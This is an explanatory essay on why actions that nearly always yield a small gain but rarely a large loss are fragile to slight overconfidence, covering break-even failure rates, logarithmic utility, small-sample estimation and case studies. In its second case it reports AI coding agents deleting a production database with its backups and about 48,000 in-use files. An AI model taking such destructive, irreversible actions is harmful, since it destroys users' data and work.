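# Why near-certain, small-gain actions are fragile to slight overconfidence

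## Near-certain small gains with a rare large loss

A near-certain small-gain action nearly always brings a small gain but on rare occasions causes a loss many times larger. Examples include selling insurance against a rare disaster and tailgating to save a minute on the drive home. The journalist Martin Wolf and the economist John Kay named investments of this kind "Taleb distributions", after the trader and writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Traders call it picking up nickels in front of a steamroller. Whether such an action brings a net gain on average depends on its failure rate, which is small, hard to observe and easy to get slightly wrong. Someone who slightly underestimates that rate can keep choosing an action that loses on average, because they may see only successes for long stretches.

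Merced Property & Casualty was a small Californian insurer founded in 1906. In the early 2010s it collected about $4 million a year in net premiums, mostly on homes, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Report of Examination of the Merced Property & Casualty Company* (2016). Its net income over the four years to the end of 2014 was $4.6 million. It also bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but at the end of 2014 that cover stopped at $10 million for any one event. In November 2018 the Camp Fire burned down most of the town of Paradise. Merced had about $23 million in assets and expected $64 million in claims, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Eight days after the fire started, its officials told the state that the company was heading for insolvency.

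The second case involves a software agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website. To save 5 to 10 dollars a month, he put the site on the same cloud setup as an existing course platform, against the agent's advice. Because a configuration file was missing, the software created duplicates of existing servers, and Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates. He recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent loaded an old file listing the real system and ran a command that destroyed everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Clean-ups like this usually go well, which is why people delegate them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*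 describes another agent that completed most of its repair tasks but, in under two minutes of one job, deleted about 48,000 files that were in use.

LJM, an investment firm in Chicago, sold options, contracts that in this case paid the buyer mostly if the American stock market fell sharply. LJM collected a premium on each contract and kept it as long as the market stayed calm. In its *Complaint* (2021) against the firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, compared the business to selling insurance and described its risks as "remote but extreme". Over two trading days in February 2018, LJM's funds lost about 80 percent of their value, more than a billion dollars.

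### The terms and a running example

An agent is anything that chooses whether to act, such as a person, a firm or a program. The gain, G, is how much better off the agent is if the action succeeds than if it had not acted. The loss, L, is how much worse off it is if the action fails. The failure rate, q, is the true probability that the action fails. An agent never sees q directly. It has an estimated failure rate, which may be a calculated figure or only the level of risk that its choices imply.

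The expected value of an action is its average result per try. The rule for computing it was already common ground in 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli wrote the essay that appeared in English as Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*: multiply each possible gain by the number of ways in which it can occur, add up the products, and divide by the total number of equally likely cases. A near-certain small-gain action has only two results. It brings G with probability 1 − q and costs L with probability q, so its expected value is

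(1 − q)G − qL = G − q(G + L).

The running example is an action that gains 10 dollars when it succeeds and costs 9,990 dollars when it fails. One can picture an insurer that charges 10 dollars for a policy paying 10,000: if the disaster comes, the insurer pays out 10,000, keeps the premium, and is 9,990 dollars worse off than if it had never sold the policy. Or one can picture a program that saves 10 dollars of storage by deleting a folder, and does 9,990 dollars of damage if somebody needed it. Since G + L is 10,000 dollars, the expected value is 10 − 10,000q dollars. An action that fails once in 2,000 tries earns 5 dollars on average. One that fails once in 500 tries loses 10 dollars on average. (The two meet at zero when the action fails once in 1,000 tries, the break-even failure rate.)

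Those are success rates of 99.95 and 99.8 percent, which most people would call the same number. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) uses the usual example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Overconfidence means stating a higher probability of success than the actual success rate. An agent that states 99.95 percent and succeeds 99.8 percent of the time is overconfident by 0.15 percentage points, which would be negligible in a weather forecast.

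Taleb thinks calibration is a poor guide to real decisions because it measures how often something happens and ignores how much is lost when it does. He describes a trader who says the market will go up but has bet on a fall. A rise is more likely, but a fall could be very large, so the bet on a fall has the better expected value. Whoever took the other side of that bet would be right most of the time and lose money on average. An agent that keeps taking a near-certain small-gain action at too high a failure rate is in the same position.

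Tail risk is the part of the expected loss that comes from rare, extreme outcomes. In the running example it is the whole expected loss, because the only bad outcome is a rare loss of fixed size. Real disasters vary in size. When losses are fat-tailed, meaning that the very largest ones weigh heavily in the average, the average loss beyond a high threshold is well above the threshold. For the standard family of such distributions, Taleb gives the ratio of that average to the threshold as α/(α − 1), where α is smaller for heavier tails. At α = 1.15, which he uses in one illustration, the ratio is about 7.7. Someone who budgets 10,000 dollars for "a loss of 10,000 dollars or more" would then underestimate the average loss by a factor of nearly eight, even with the probability exactly right.

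So L has to be the average loss from a failure, including the worst failures, and an agent can underestimate it just as it can underestimate q. The SEC alleged a similar underestimate at LJM, which told investors in its main fund to expect a worst daily loss of about 20 percent. According to the SEC, the firm got that figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, around 9 percent, and rounding up.

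### Why the loss must far exceed the gain

A high chance of success and a small payoff do not by themselves make an action fragile. Most of what people and programs do fits that description, such as sending a routine message, looking up a fact, or trying the nearer shop first. If failure loses nothing beyond the missed gain, so that L is zero, the expected value is (1 − q)G, which is positive for any failure rate below 100 percent. An agent could be wildly overconfident about such an action and still be right to take it. Overconfidence could hurt only by making the agent pass over a better use of its time, and if its estimate is only slightly off, that alternative is only slightly better.

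The table shows the same misjudgement with different losses. In every row, the gain is 10 dollars, and the agent believes the action fails once in 2,000 tries when it actually fails once in 500.

| Loss when the action fails | Average result the agent expects | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 9.995 dollars | 9.98 dollars |
| 10 dollars | 9.99 dollars | 9.96 dollars |
| 990 dollars | 9.50 dollars | 8.00 dollars |
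| 9,990 dollars | 5.00 dollars | −10.00 dollars |

The difference between the two results is the error in the failure rate, 0.0015, times G + L. If L is zero, the difference is 1.5 cents per action. If L is 99 times the gain, this agent still makes a profit, but a smaller one than it expects. If L is 9,990 dollars, the difference is 15 dollars per action, which is more than the 10-dollar gain.

A large loss is therefore necessary for the fragility, but not sufficient. If the action in the running example failed once in a million tries, an agent that believed it failed once in ten million would be off by a factor of ten but still right to act, gaining 9.99 dollars on average. The action is fragile when its true failure rate is close to the rate at which the rare losses cancel the small gains. Insurers and option sellers probably often operate near that rate, since competition pushes premiums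 down towards the payouts that sellers expect.

A strategy's reputation for rare large losses doesn't prove that it has them. Fixed-income arbitrage, trading on small price differences between related bonds, had such a reputation. Duarte, Longstaff and Yu (2007), in *Risk and Return in Fixed-Income Arbitrage*, examined the returns of several widely used strategies and found that many had positive skew: their extreme results tended to be gains rather than losses. Steady small profits are still a reason to check for rare large losses.

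### Worth, knowledge and survival

After a disaster, people tend to ask whether the action was a mistake. This could mean that the action wasn't worth taking at its true failure rate, that the agent didn't know that rate, or that the agent couldn't survive the loss. An action can be a mistake in any one of these ways without being a mistake in the others.

Whether the action was worth taking depends only on G, L and q, and a single failure is weak evidence about it. A once-in-a-century fire can ruin an insurer whose premiums were fair as easily as one whose premiums were too low. In Merced's case the evidence is mixed. United Policyholders' *Insurer goes bust from Camp Fire with millions in claims unpaid* reports that the California insurance department checked the records of other insurers with business in the burned region and "could not find another company in a similar situation", so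 insuring homes there was not ruinous in itself. But Merced's margins were thin before the fire. In 2014 its claims and expenses exceeded its premiums by about $620,000, and only investment income put it in profit. In 2017 it made a small loss overall.

Grigorev's agent had reported that it was deleting duplicates, and deleting real duplicates would have been harmless. Fortune (2026) traced the error to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which gave the software wrong information about which servers were real. The destructive command also looked reasonable to Grigorev, who saw the agent's explanation and let it run. The estimated failure rate was far too low, even though nobody involved had a reason to lie about it.

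LJM is a less clear example. The SEC alleged that the firm's own stress tests, run every trading day, regularly showed possible losses far above 20 percent, and that the managers ignored them while the funds grew and the fees came in. If so, the investors underestimated the possible losses, while the managers had better figures. The managers and their firms settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2025). Many bad bets of this kind may be due more to one party collecting the gains while another bears the losses than to anyone's overconfidence, so they shouldn't all be counted as evidence of overconfidence.

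Whether an agent survives a failure depends on how much money it has, which the expected value leaves out. At a failure rate of one in 2,000, the action in the running example earns 5 dollars on average, regardless of the agent's wealth. A failure would barely affect an agent with a million dollars, but an agent with 5,000 dollars could not pay for it.

In *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, Peters and Adamou (2015) judge a contract by its effect on how fast each party's wealth grows over time. For wealth that compounds, that rate is the average change in its logarithm. An insurer with 100,000 dollars that sells the 10-dollar policy at this failure rate gains about 0.005 percent in growth per policy. An insurer with 10,000 dollars loses about 0.25 percent because one claim would leave it with 10 dollars, even though each sale still earns 5 dollars on average. A customer with 11,000 dollars,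 10,000 of it in the thing at risk, gives up 5 dollars on average by buying the policy. But going uninsured lowers the customer's growth by about 0.12 percent, while paying the premium lowers it by 0.09 percent. The policy therefore raises growth for both the customer and the richer insurer.

Peters and Adamou offer this as the solution to an old puzzle about why two parties would both sign a contract that raises the expected wealth of only one of them. The classical answer is that people value an extra dollar less the more they have, or that one party knows something the other does not. If the value of money follows the logarithm of wealth, the classical calculation gives the same results as the growth rate in these examples. In both accounts a large loss should count for more than its dollar amount, so the dispute is over why it should.

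Merced failed most plainly on survival. One house burning down would have cost the company about $150,000 under its 2014 reinsurance. But it expanded northwards after an Idaho group bought it in 2013, and it ended up with $141 million of cover in the area of a single fire, which caused losses on many separate policies at once. Grigorev's platform survived, mostly by luck, because the hosting company found a copy of the database that its customer could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Most of those records might have been lost permanently. The recovery reduced the loss to a day's outage and a cloud bill about 10 percent higher, but it did not change the failure rate.

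If a single failure can ruin an agent, a better estimate of q will not protect it. Having more money doesn't help if the action loses on average, because it only lets the agent take the action more times. In the running example, if the action fails once in 500 tries, an agent rich enough to take it 1,000 times will lose 10,000 dollars on average, when it expected to earn 5,000.

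## How small an error turns the gain into a loss

An action earns money on average as long as its expected value, G − q(G + L), is above zero. Setting that expression equal to zero and solving for q gives the break-even failure rate:

q* = G / (G + L).

In the running example this is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1 percent. One failure wipes out the profit from 999 successes, so the action has to succeed 999 times in every 1,000 just to come out even. Putting q* back into the expected value turns it into

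(G + L) × (q* − q).

The average result per action is therefore the break-even failure rate minus the true failure rate, multiplied by the difference in payoff between a success and a failure. An agent that estimates a failure rate of 0.05 percent when the true rate is 0.2 percent thinks it is 0.05 percentage points below the break-even rate, but it is 0.1 points above it. It therefore loses an average of 10 dollars per action instead of gaining the 5 dollars it expects.

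The same threshold appears in several fields under other names. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, rates forecasts with a "cost-loss" model from the 1950s. In that model, a user can pay a fixed cost to prepare for bad weather, or spend nothing and take a loss if it comes. Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss. If spending 10 dollars prevents a 10,000-dollar loss, preparing is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1 percent.

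*Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the threshold as the confidence a program's prediction needs before anyone acts on it. If a wrong prediction loses u times what a right one gains, the required confidence is u/(1 + u). That is 80 percent when the loss is four times the gain, and 99.9 percent in the running example, where the loss is 999 times the gain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the formula in reverse to design tests for chatbots, working out the penalty from the required confidence. If a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident, it should lose 9 points for a wrong answer, gain 1 for a right answer and get nothing for "I don't know". He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained language models with a variant of this scoring rule. The training made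 a small model more careful. About 68 percent of its answers were right when the instructions set a 10 percent confidence target, and about 81 percent were right when the target was 90 percent. But 81 percent is still below the 90 percent needed to break even. With 9 points off for each error, the model would have lost about 0.9 points per answer, while answering "I don't know" would have scored zero. The researchers did not train or test targets above 90 percent, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model would do at 99.9.

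The failure rate in the formula is the rate among the actions the agent actually takes. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, works out the medical case, in which doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Treating them does more good than treating nobody exactly when the observed rate of illness among them is above that threshold. The model's accuracy for other patients doesn't affect this comparison. Similarly, an agent's estimates can be right on average across all the actions it considers, and the agent can still lose money on the ones it takes.

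### Errors in percentage points

In the running example, each extra hundredth of a percentage point in the failure rate costs the agent one dollar per action on average. On a bet that wins or loses 10 dollars, G + L is only 20 dollars, so the full error of 0.15 points lowers the average result by 3 cents.

Such a bet would earn 5 dollars on average if it failed 25 percent of the time. The agent's estimate of the failure rate could then be 25 percentage points too low before the average gain disappeared. The action in the running example also seems to earn 5 dollars on average at an estimated failure rate of 0.05 percent, but an error of only 0.05 percentage points, 500 times smaller, would erase that gain.

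A tiny error can also turn an even bet from a gain into a loss if the bet's failure rate is close enough to the break-even rate of 50 percent, but it doesn't matter much. The bet earns a cent on average at a failure rate of 49.95 percent and loses 2 cents at 50.1 percent.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that when payoffs range from 0 to 1, the average loss from trusting miscalibrated probabilities is at most twice the ECE per decision. This limit grows in proportion to the payoffs. An ECE of 0.15 percentage points can therefore cost at most 6 cents per decision on the 10-dollar bet, but up to 30 dollars in the running example. The actual loss in the running example is 10 dollars on average, because the agent acts where a calibrated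 agent would have declined.

Many errors do no harm. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who predicts a 40 percent chance of rain when the true chance is 20 percent, and 60 percent when it is 80 percent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 percentage points, which is very poor. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent makes the same choices as with perfect forecasts, because each forecast is on the same side of 50 percent as the true chance. Likewise, an agent that estimates a failure rate of 0.001 percent when the true rate is 0.05 percent is wrong by a factor of 50 but loses nothing if both rates are low enough to justify acting. Errors do harm near the threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports the same for medical treatment decisions.

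*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring this kind of loss directly from an agent's record can give badly wrong results. If every forecast in the record is a slightly different number, each has only one outcome to compare it with. In hindsight, a better choice was then available almost every time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have caused large losses, however long the record. Rounding the forecasts so that many share the same value solves the problem, but for near-certain actions the rounding has to be very fine, because rounding down to whole percentages turns both 99.95% and 99.8% into 99%.

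Overestimating the failure rate is also an error, but it costs an agent at most the 10-dollar gain it misses by wrongly declining the action. If the agent instead underestimates the rate and wrongly takes the action, it loses 10 dollars on average at a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, 40 dollars at 0.5 percent and 90 dollars at 1 percent.

Mistakes about G and L have the same effect as mistakes about q. If a failure costs twice what the agent believes, the break-even rate drops from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and the apparent 5-dollar profit disappears. The same happens if a success saves 5 dollars instead of 10. Taleb points out that someone can overestimate the probability of a disaster and still underestimate the expected loss. Suppose the agent estimates a failure rate of 0.08 percent and an average failure cost of 9,990 dollars, but the true figures are 0.05 percent and 30,000 dollars. The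 agent expects to earn 2 dollars per action but loses 5 on average, even though it overestimated the failure rate.

### The same errors as ratios

A sceptic could reply that errors should be measured as ratios rather than in percentage points. If the true figure is 0.2 percent, nobody would call an estimate of 0.05 percent "nearly right", because it is wrong by a factor of four. When errors are measured this way, near-certain, small-gain actions are no more fragile than ordinary bets.

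The algebra supports the sceptic. Dividing the expected value by the gain gives

expected value / G = 1 − q/q*.

So the average result, as a share of the gain, depends only on the ratio of the failure rate to the break-even rate. The table shows this for the running example and the 10-dollar bet, starting from failure rates at which both earn 5 dollars on average.

| Failure rate compared with the estimate | Running example | Bet that wins or loses 10 dollars | Average result of either |
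|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.05% | 25% | 5 dollars |
| Twice as high | 0.1% | 50% | 0 dollars |
| Four times as high | 0.2% | 100% | −10 dollars |

The comparison changes a little when the error is measured in odds, the number of failures per success. The running example breaks even when its odds of failing double, from 1 to 1,999 to about 1 to 999. The 10-dollar bet breaks even when its odds of failing triple, from 1 to 3 to 1 to 1. If the odds quadruple, the bet loses about 1.43 dollars on average, while the running example still loses about 10 dollars. The ordinary bet is somewhat more forgiving by this measure, but an error of a factor of two or three is enough to eliminate the average gain from either one.

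The closer an action is to break-even, the less its failure probability can exceed the estimate before the action becomes a loss. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) gives an engineering example that is very close to break-even. NDE stands for non-destructive evaluation, the inspection of structures without damaging them. The owner of a system can repair it for 1 unit, or leave it alone and risk a failure that costs 800. The probability of failure is about 0.12 percent without a repair and 0.01 percent with one. Leaving the system alone costs 0.94 units on average and repairing it costs 1.08, so leaving it alone is better. But repairing becomes better once the failure probability without a repair exceeds 0.135 percent, which is only about 15 percent, or less than two hundredths of a percentage point, above the estimate.

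This close to the threshold, chance can determine the decision. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, study factories that approve a production process if the quality score from a sample, often of 20 to 50 items, meets a fixed minimum. When the true quality is exactly at that minimum, a reasonably large sample leads to approval about half the time.

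The sceptic is right about the arithmetic, so the argument depends on which errors agents actually make. Mistaking a failure rate of 100 percent for 25 percent is a fourfold underestimate, and so is mistaking 0.2 percent for 0.05 percent. But someone who takes a bet that always fails will notice within a few tries, while the agent in the running example may not notice for hundreds. Near-certain, small-gain actions are fragile to errors of a given number of percentage points, whatever the agent is like. If errors are measured as ratios, these actions are especially fragile only if agents make larger errors about rare failures than about common ones. They probably do, because rare failures leave few examples to learn from.

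### Long runs of success

If the tries are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q) to the power n. The table compares the true failure rate of 0.2 percent with the agent's estimate of 0.05 percent.

| Actions taken | Chance of no failure at 0.2% | Chance of no failure at 0.05% | Profit if nothing fails | Average total result at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 95% | 1,000 dollars | −1,000 dollars |
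| 300 | 55% | 86% | 3,000 dollars | −3,000 dollars |
| 1,000 | 14% | 61% | 10,000 dollars | −10,000 dollars |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 22% | 30,000 dollars | −30,000 dollars |

After 300 actions, there is a 55 percent chance that the agent has had no failures and is 3,000 dollars ahead. In 33 percent of cases it has had one failure and is down 7,000 dollars, and in the remaining 12 percent it has had at least two and is down 17,000 or more. Because of these failures, the average result is a loss of 3,000 dollars.

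An agent learns very little from 300 successes in a row. It would see such a run 86 percent of the time if its estimate were correct and 55 percent of the time at the true rate, so the run favours the wrong estimate over the right one by about 1.6 to 1. An agent that treats each success as a sign of its own skill will become more confident during such a run.

Over 1,000 actions, the agent has an 86 percent chance of failing at least once. There is a 27 percent chance of exactly one failure, which brings its total to zero, and a 59 percent chance of two or more, which leaves it with a loss. On average, the agent succeeds 499 times before its first failure, earning 4,990 dollars, and then loses 9,990.

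These figures all assume that failures are independent, but often they aren't. Merced's policies failed together because one fire burned many houses. Suppose the actions in the running example come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, with the same failure rate of 0.2 percent. The average result per action is still a loss of 10 dollars, but each group failure costs 99,900 dollars. 300 actions now carry only 30 separate chances of failure, so the probability of no failures rises from 55 to 94 percent.

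Repeating a gamble makes its average result easier to see but doesn't change it. Peters and Adamou quote a 1959 statistics textbook that advises repeating a gamble with a positive expected value many times, on the grounds that one's money is bound to increase eventually. The advice backfires for an agent that has the failure rate wrong and so keeps repeating a gamble with a negative expected value. It can also backfire for an agent that has the rate exactly right but runs out of money before the increase comes.

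### When the agent cannot afford the loss

Suppose the agent has only 10,000 dollars, and a failure would leave it with 10. If it counts outcomes in dollars, its break-even failure rate is 0.1 percent, the same as a millionaire's.

Logarithmic utility is the standard way to give such a loss more than its dollar weight. It values money by the logarithm of the owner's wealth, so that doubling one's money is worth the same whether one starts with 100 dollars or a million. A success then adds ln(10,010/10,000), or about 0.0010, to the agent's utility, and a failure subtracts ln(10,000/10), or about 6.9. The break-even rate has the same form as before, with these two numbers in place of G and L:

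0.0009995 / (0.0009995 + 6.908) ≈ 0.0145 percent.

The break-even failure rate is about one in 6,900 tries, a seventh of the break-even rate calculated in dollars. If the action fails 0.05 percent of the time, the agent should decline even if it knows this rate exactly, because it is more than three times the one-in-6,900 rate. The gap between the two break-even rates shrinks as the agent gets richer.

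| Agent's total wealth | Break-even failure rate with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|
| 9,990 dollars or less | none above zero |
| 10,000 dollars | 0.0145% |
| 12,500 dollars | 0.050% |
| 20,000 dollars | 0.072% |
| 100,000 dollars | 0.095% |
| 1,000,000 dollars | 0.0995% |

The logarithm makes almost no difference for the millionaire. Peters and Adamou prove more generally that when the possible loss is small compared with the agent's wealth, judging by growth and judging by expected value lead to the same choices. They add that an insurer which looks only at expected profit will sell a policy whose payout is larger than everything it owns, and will eventually go bankrupt.

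Bernoulli made this calculation for shipping insurance. A merchant wants to insure a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where 5 ships in 100 are lost, and the price is 800 rubles. The seller of the insurance makes 300 rubles on average, but Bernoulli finds that nobody with less than about 14,243 rubles should sell it. If the price is below 500 rubles, nobody should sell it, however rich, because the seller loses money on average.

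Bernoulli used a logarithm because he thought it likely that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already owns. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached the logarithm without any assumption about how people value money. He considered a gambler who bets repeatedly at even odds and wins more often than not. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected value, but with probability one the gambler eventually goes broke. With a 60 percent chance of winning, ten such bets multiply the gambler's money by about 6 on average, yet the chance of having any money left is 0.6 percent. Kelly showed that a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of their capital will, in the long run, almost certainly get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fixed fraction. For a 60 percent chance, that means staking a fifth of one's capital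 each time.

His argument depends on the gambler reinvesting the winnings. In his own counterexample, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet, and who may not reinvest what he wins, should maximise the expected value of each bet. Many near-certain small-gain actions are closer to this case. A large company may run a program that saves 10 dollars at a time and pay for the occasional disaster out of a much larger budget. The relevant wealth is then the company's, so the break-even rate is again close to 0.1 percent. That rate does not apply to a freelancer running the same program on a client's only copy of some files.

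The figure of 0.0145 percent shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve when the agent is almost broke. In a 1728 letter that Bernoulli quotes, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested measuring the value of wealth by its square root. The break-even rate for the agent with 10,000 dollars is then about 0.052 percent, so the action is just barely acceptable at a true rate of 0.05 percent. The figure also depends on what counts as wealth. Bernoulli included the ability to earn a living, so that even a beggar owned something. If the agent expects future earnings worth another 10,000 dollars today, and the failure would not destroy those too, its break-even rate rises from 0.0145 to 0.072 percent.

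## Why a very low failure rate is hard to know

An agent can estimate how often an action fails by counting failures or by working out how the action might go wrong. At rates near 0.1 percent, counting takes thousands of tries. Reasoning is quicker, but it leaves out the chance that the agent has misunderstood its situation, and that chance can easily exceed 0.1 percent.

### Counting failures

Suppose an agent takes an action n times, the tries are independent, and it divides the number of failures by n to estimate the failure rate. A single try counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, which has a variance of q(1 − q). Averaging n tries divides the variance by n, so the standard deviation of the estimate, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the rate itself:

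√((1 − q) / (nq)).

When the failure rate q is small, the relative standard error of its estimate from n trials is close to 1/√(nq), where nq is the expected number of failures. An agent that has seen few failures therefore has a poor estimate of q, however many successes it has seen.

| Tries | Typical error if the action fails 0.1% of the time | Typical error if it fails 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
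| 100 | 316% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.5% |

After 1,000 tries, the agent's estimate of the common failure rate is typically off by about 5.5 percent of that rate, while its estimate of the rare one is typically off by as much as the rate itself. Estimating the rare rate to within 5.5 percent would take about 333,000 tries. This answers the sceptic who prefers to measure errors as ratios, because agents that learn by counting make much larger ratio errors about rare failures than about common ones.

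After 1,000 tries, the agent's estimate of the rare rate is typically off by 0.1 percentage points, and its estimate of the common rate by 1.4 points. The smaller error matters more in dollars, because it changes the expected value of each action in the running example by 10 dollars, while the larger error changes the expected value of a bet that wins or loses 10 dollars by only 27 cents.

The agent in the running example has to tell a failure rate of 0.05 percent from one of 0.2 percent. Each success is only about 1.0015 times as likely at the lower rate, while a failure is four times as likely at the higher rate, so one failure cancels the evidence from about 920 successes. The agent needs about 2,000 successes in a row to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, and it has only a 37 percent chance of such a run even if the lower rate is correct.

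Many agents have never seen the action fail, so they have only a number of successes to go on. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set the chance of n successes in a row, (1 − q)ⁿ, to 5 percent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q ≈ 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the agent would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure by now. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even complications from their keyhole operations when *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

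With 95 percent confidence, 1,000 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 0.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below the break-even rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tries without a failure. An agent with only 10,000 dollars and logarithmic utility, whose break-even rate is 0.0145 percent, would need about 20,700. Most good actions would not pass even the 3,000-try test at the first attempt. An action that fails 0.05 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of passing, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 tries. If the actions succeed or fail together in groups of ten, 3,000 of them count as only 300 tries, and a perfect record rules out only rates above 1 percent. Testing with real actions is also expensive if the action turns out to lose money.

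The rule of three gives an upper limit, but an agent also needs a best estimate to calculate an expected value. A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, a spread of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it after each try. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half a success and half a failure. Both are meant for people who know nothing about the rate in advance. The table applies them to the running example after 1,000 successes and no failures.

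| How the agent sets its failure rate | Failure rate | Expected value per action |
|---|---|---|
| Failures divided by tries | 0% | 10 dollars |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.05% | 5 dollars |
| Uniform prior | 0.1% | about 0 dollars |
| Rule of three | 0.3% | −20 dollars |

The same record supports anything from a 10-dollar gain to a 20-dollar loss. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can support conflicting decisions, and that upper limits chosen for caution can lead to bad ones. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits overstates the risk further. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent has tested each one 1,000 times without a failure. Adding up ten limits of 0.3 percent gives 3 percent for the whole task. But if the steps' combined failure rate were that high,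 1,000 tests of each would almost certainly have produced a failure. The correct 95 percent limit for the whole task is still about 0.3 percent.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using a prior that includes everything one knows instead of a conservative one. An agent that has succeeded at an action 1,000 times without a failure, and has seen a similar action fail twice in 1,000 tries, could combine the two records and estimate a failure rate of two in 2,000, or 0.1 percent. This is good advice, and for rare failures there may be no alternative. But the estimate then depends on the agent's judgement that the two actions are similar.

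### Misreading the situation

When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, and split the probability in two:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The expert's figure is P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the probability of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.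 Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a mistake can kill. The background theory or the model can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

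The test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up, critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In a safety analysis, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with a series of fallback arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. Even then, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar black holes, created by cosmic rays, would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

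Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk that the previous one is wrong, but they still think it falls short. The destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case is only one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 percent. The numbers are only illustrations, but Ord and colleagues consider it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

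Experts missed a flaw in the safety case for an earlier American collider. The case used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the opposite. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

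That outcome points to the weakest part of the collider argument, the value of P(X|not A). A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and we have no record of similar experiments from which to count how often a flaw led to disaster. The formula itself is a rule of probability, and it is most convincing against extreme claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, at a conference, spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Accepting such a figure as the overall risk means believing that the chance of a disastrous mistake in the argument is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

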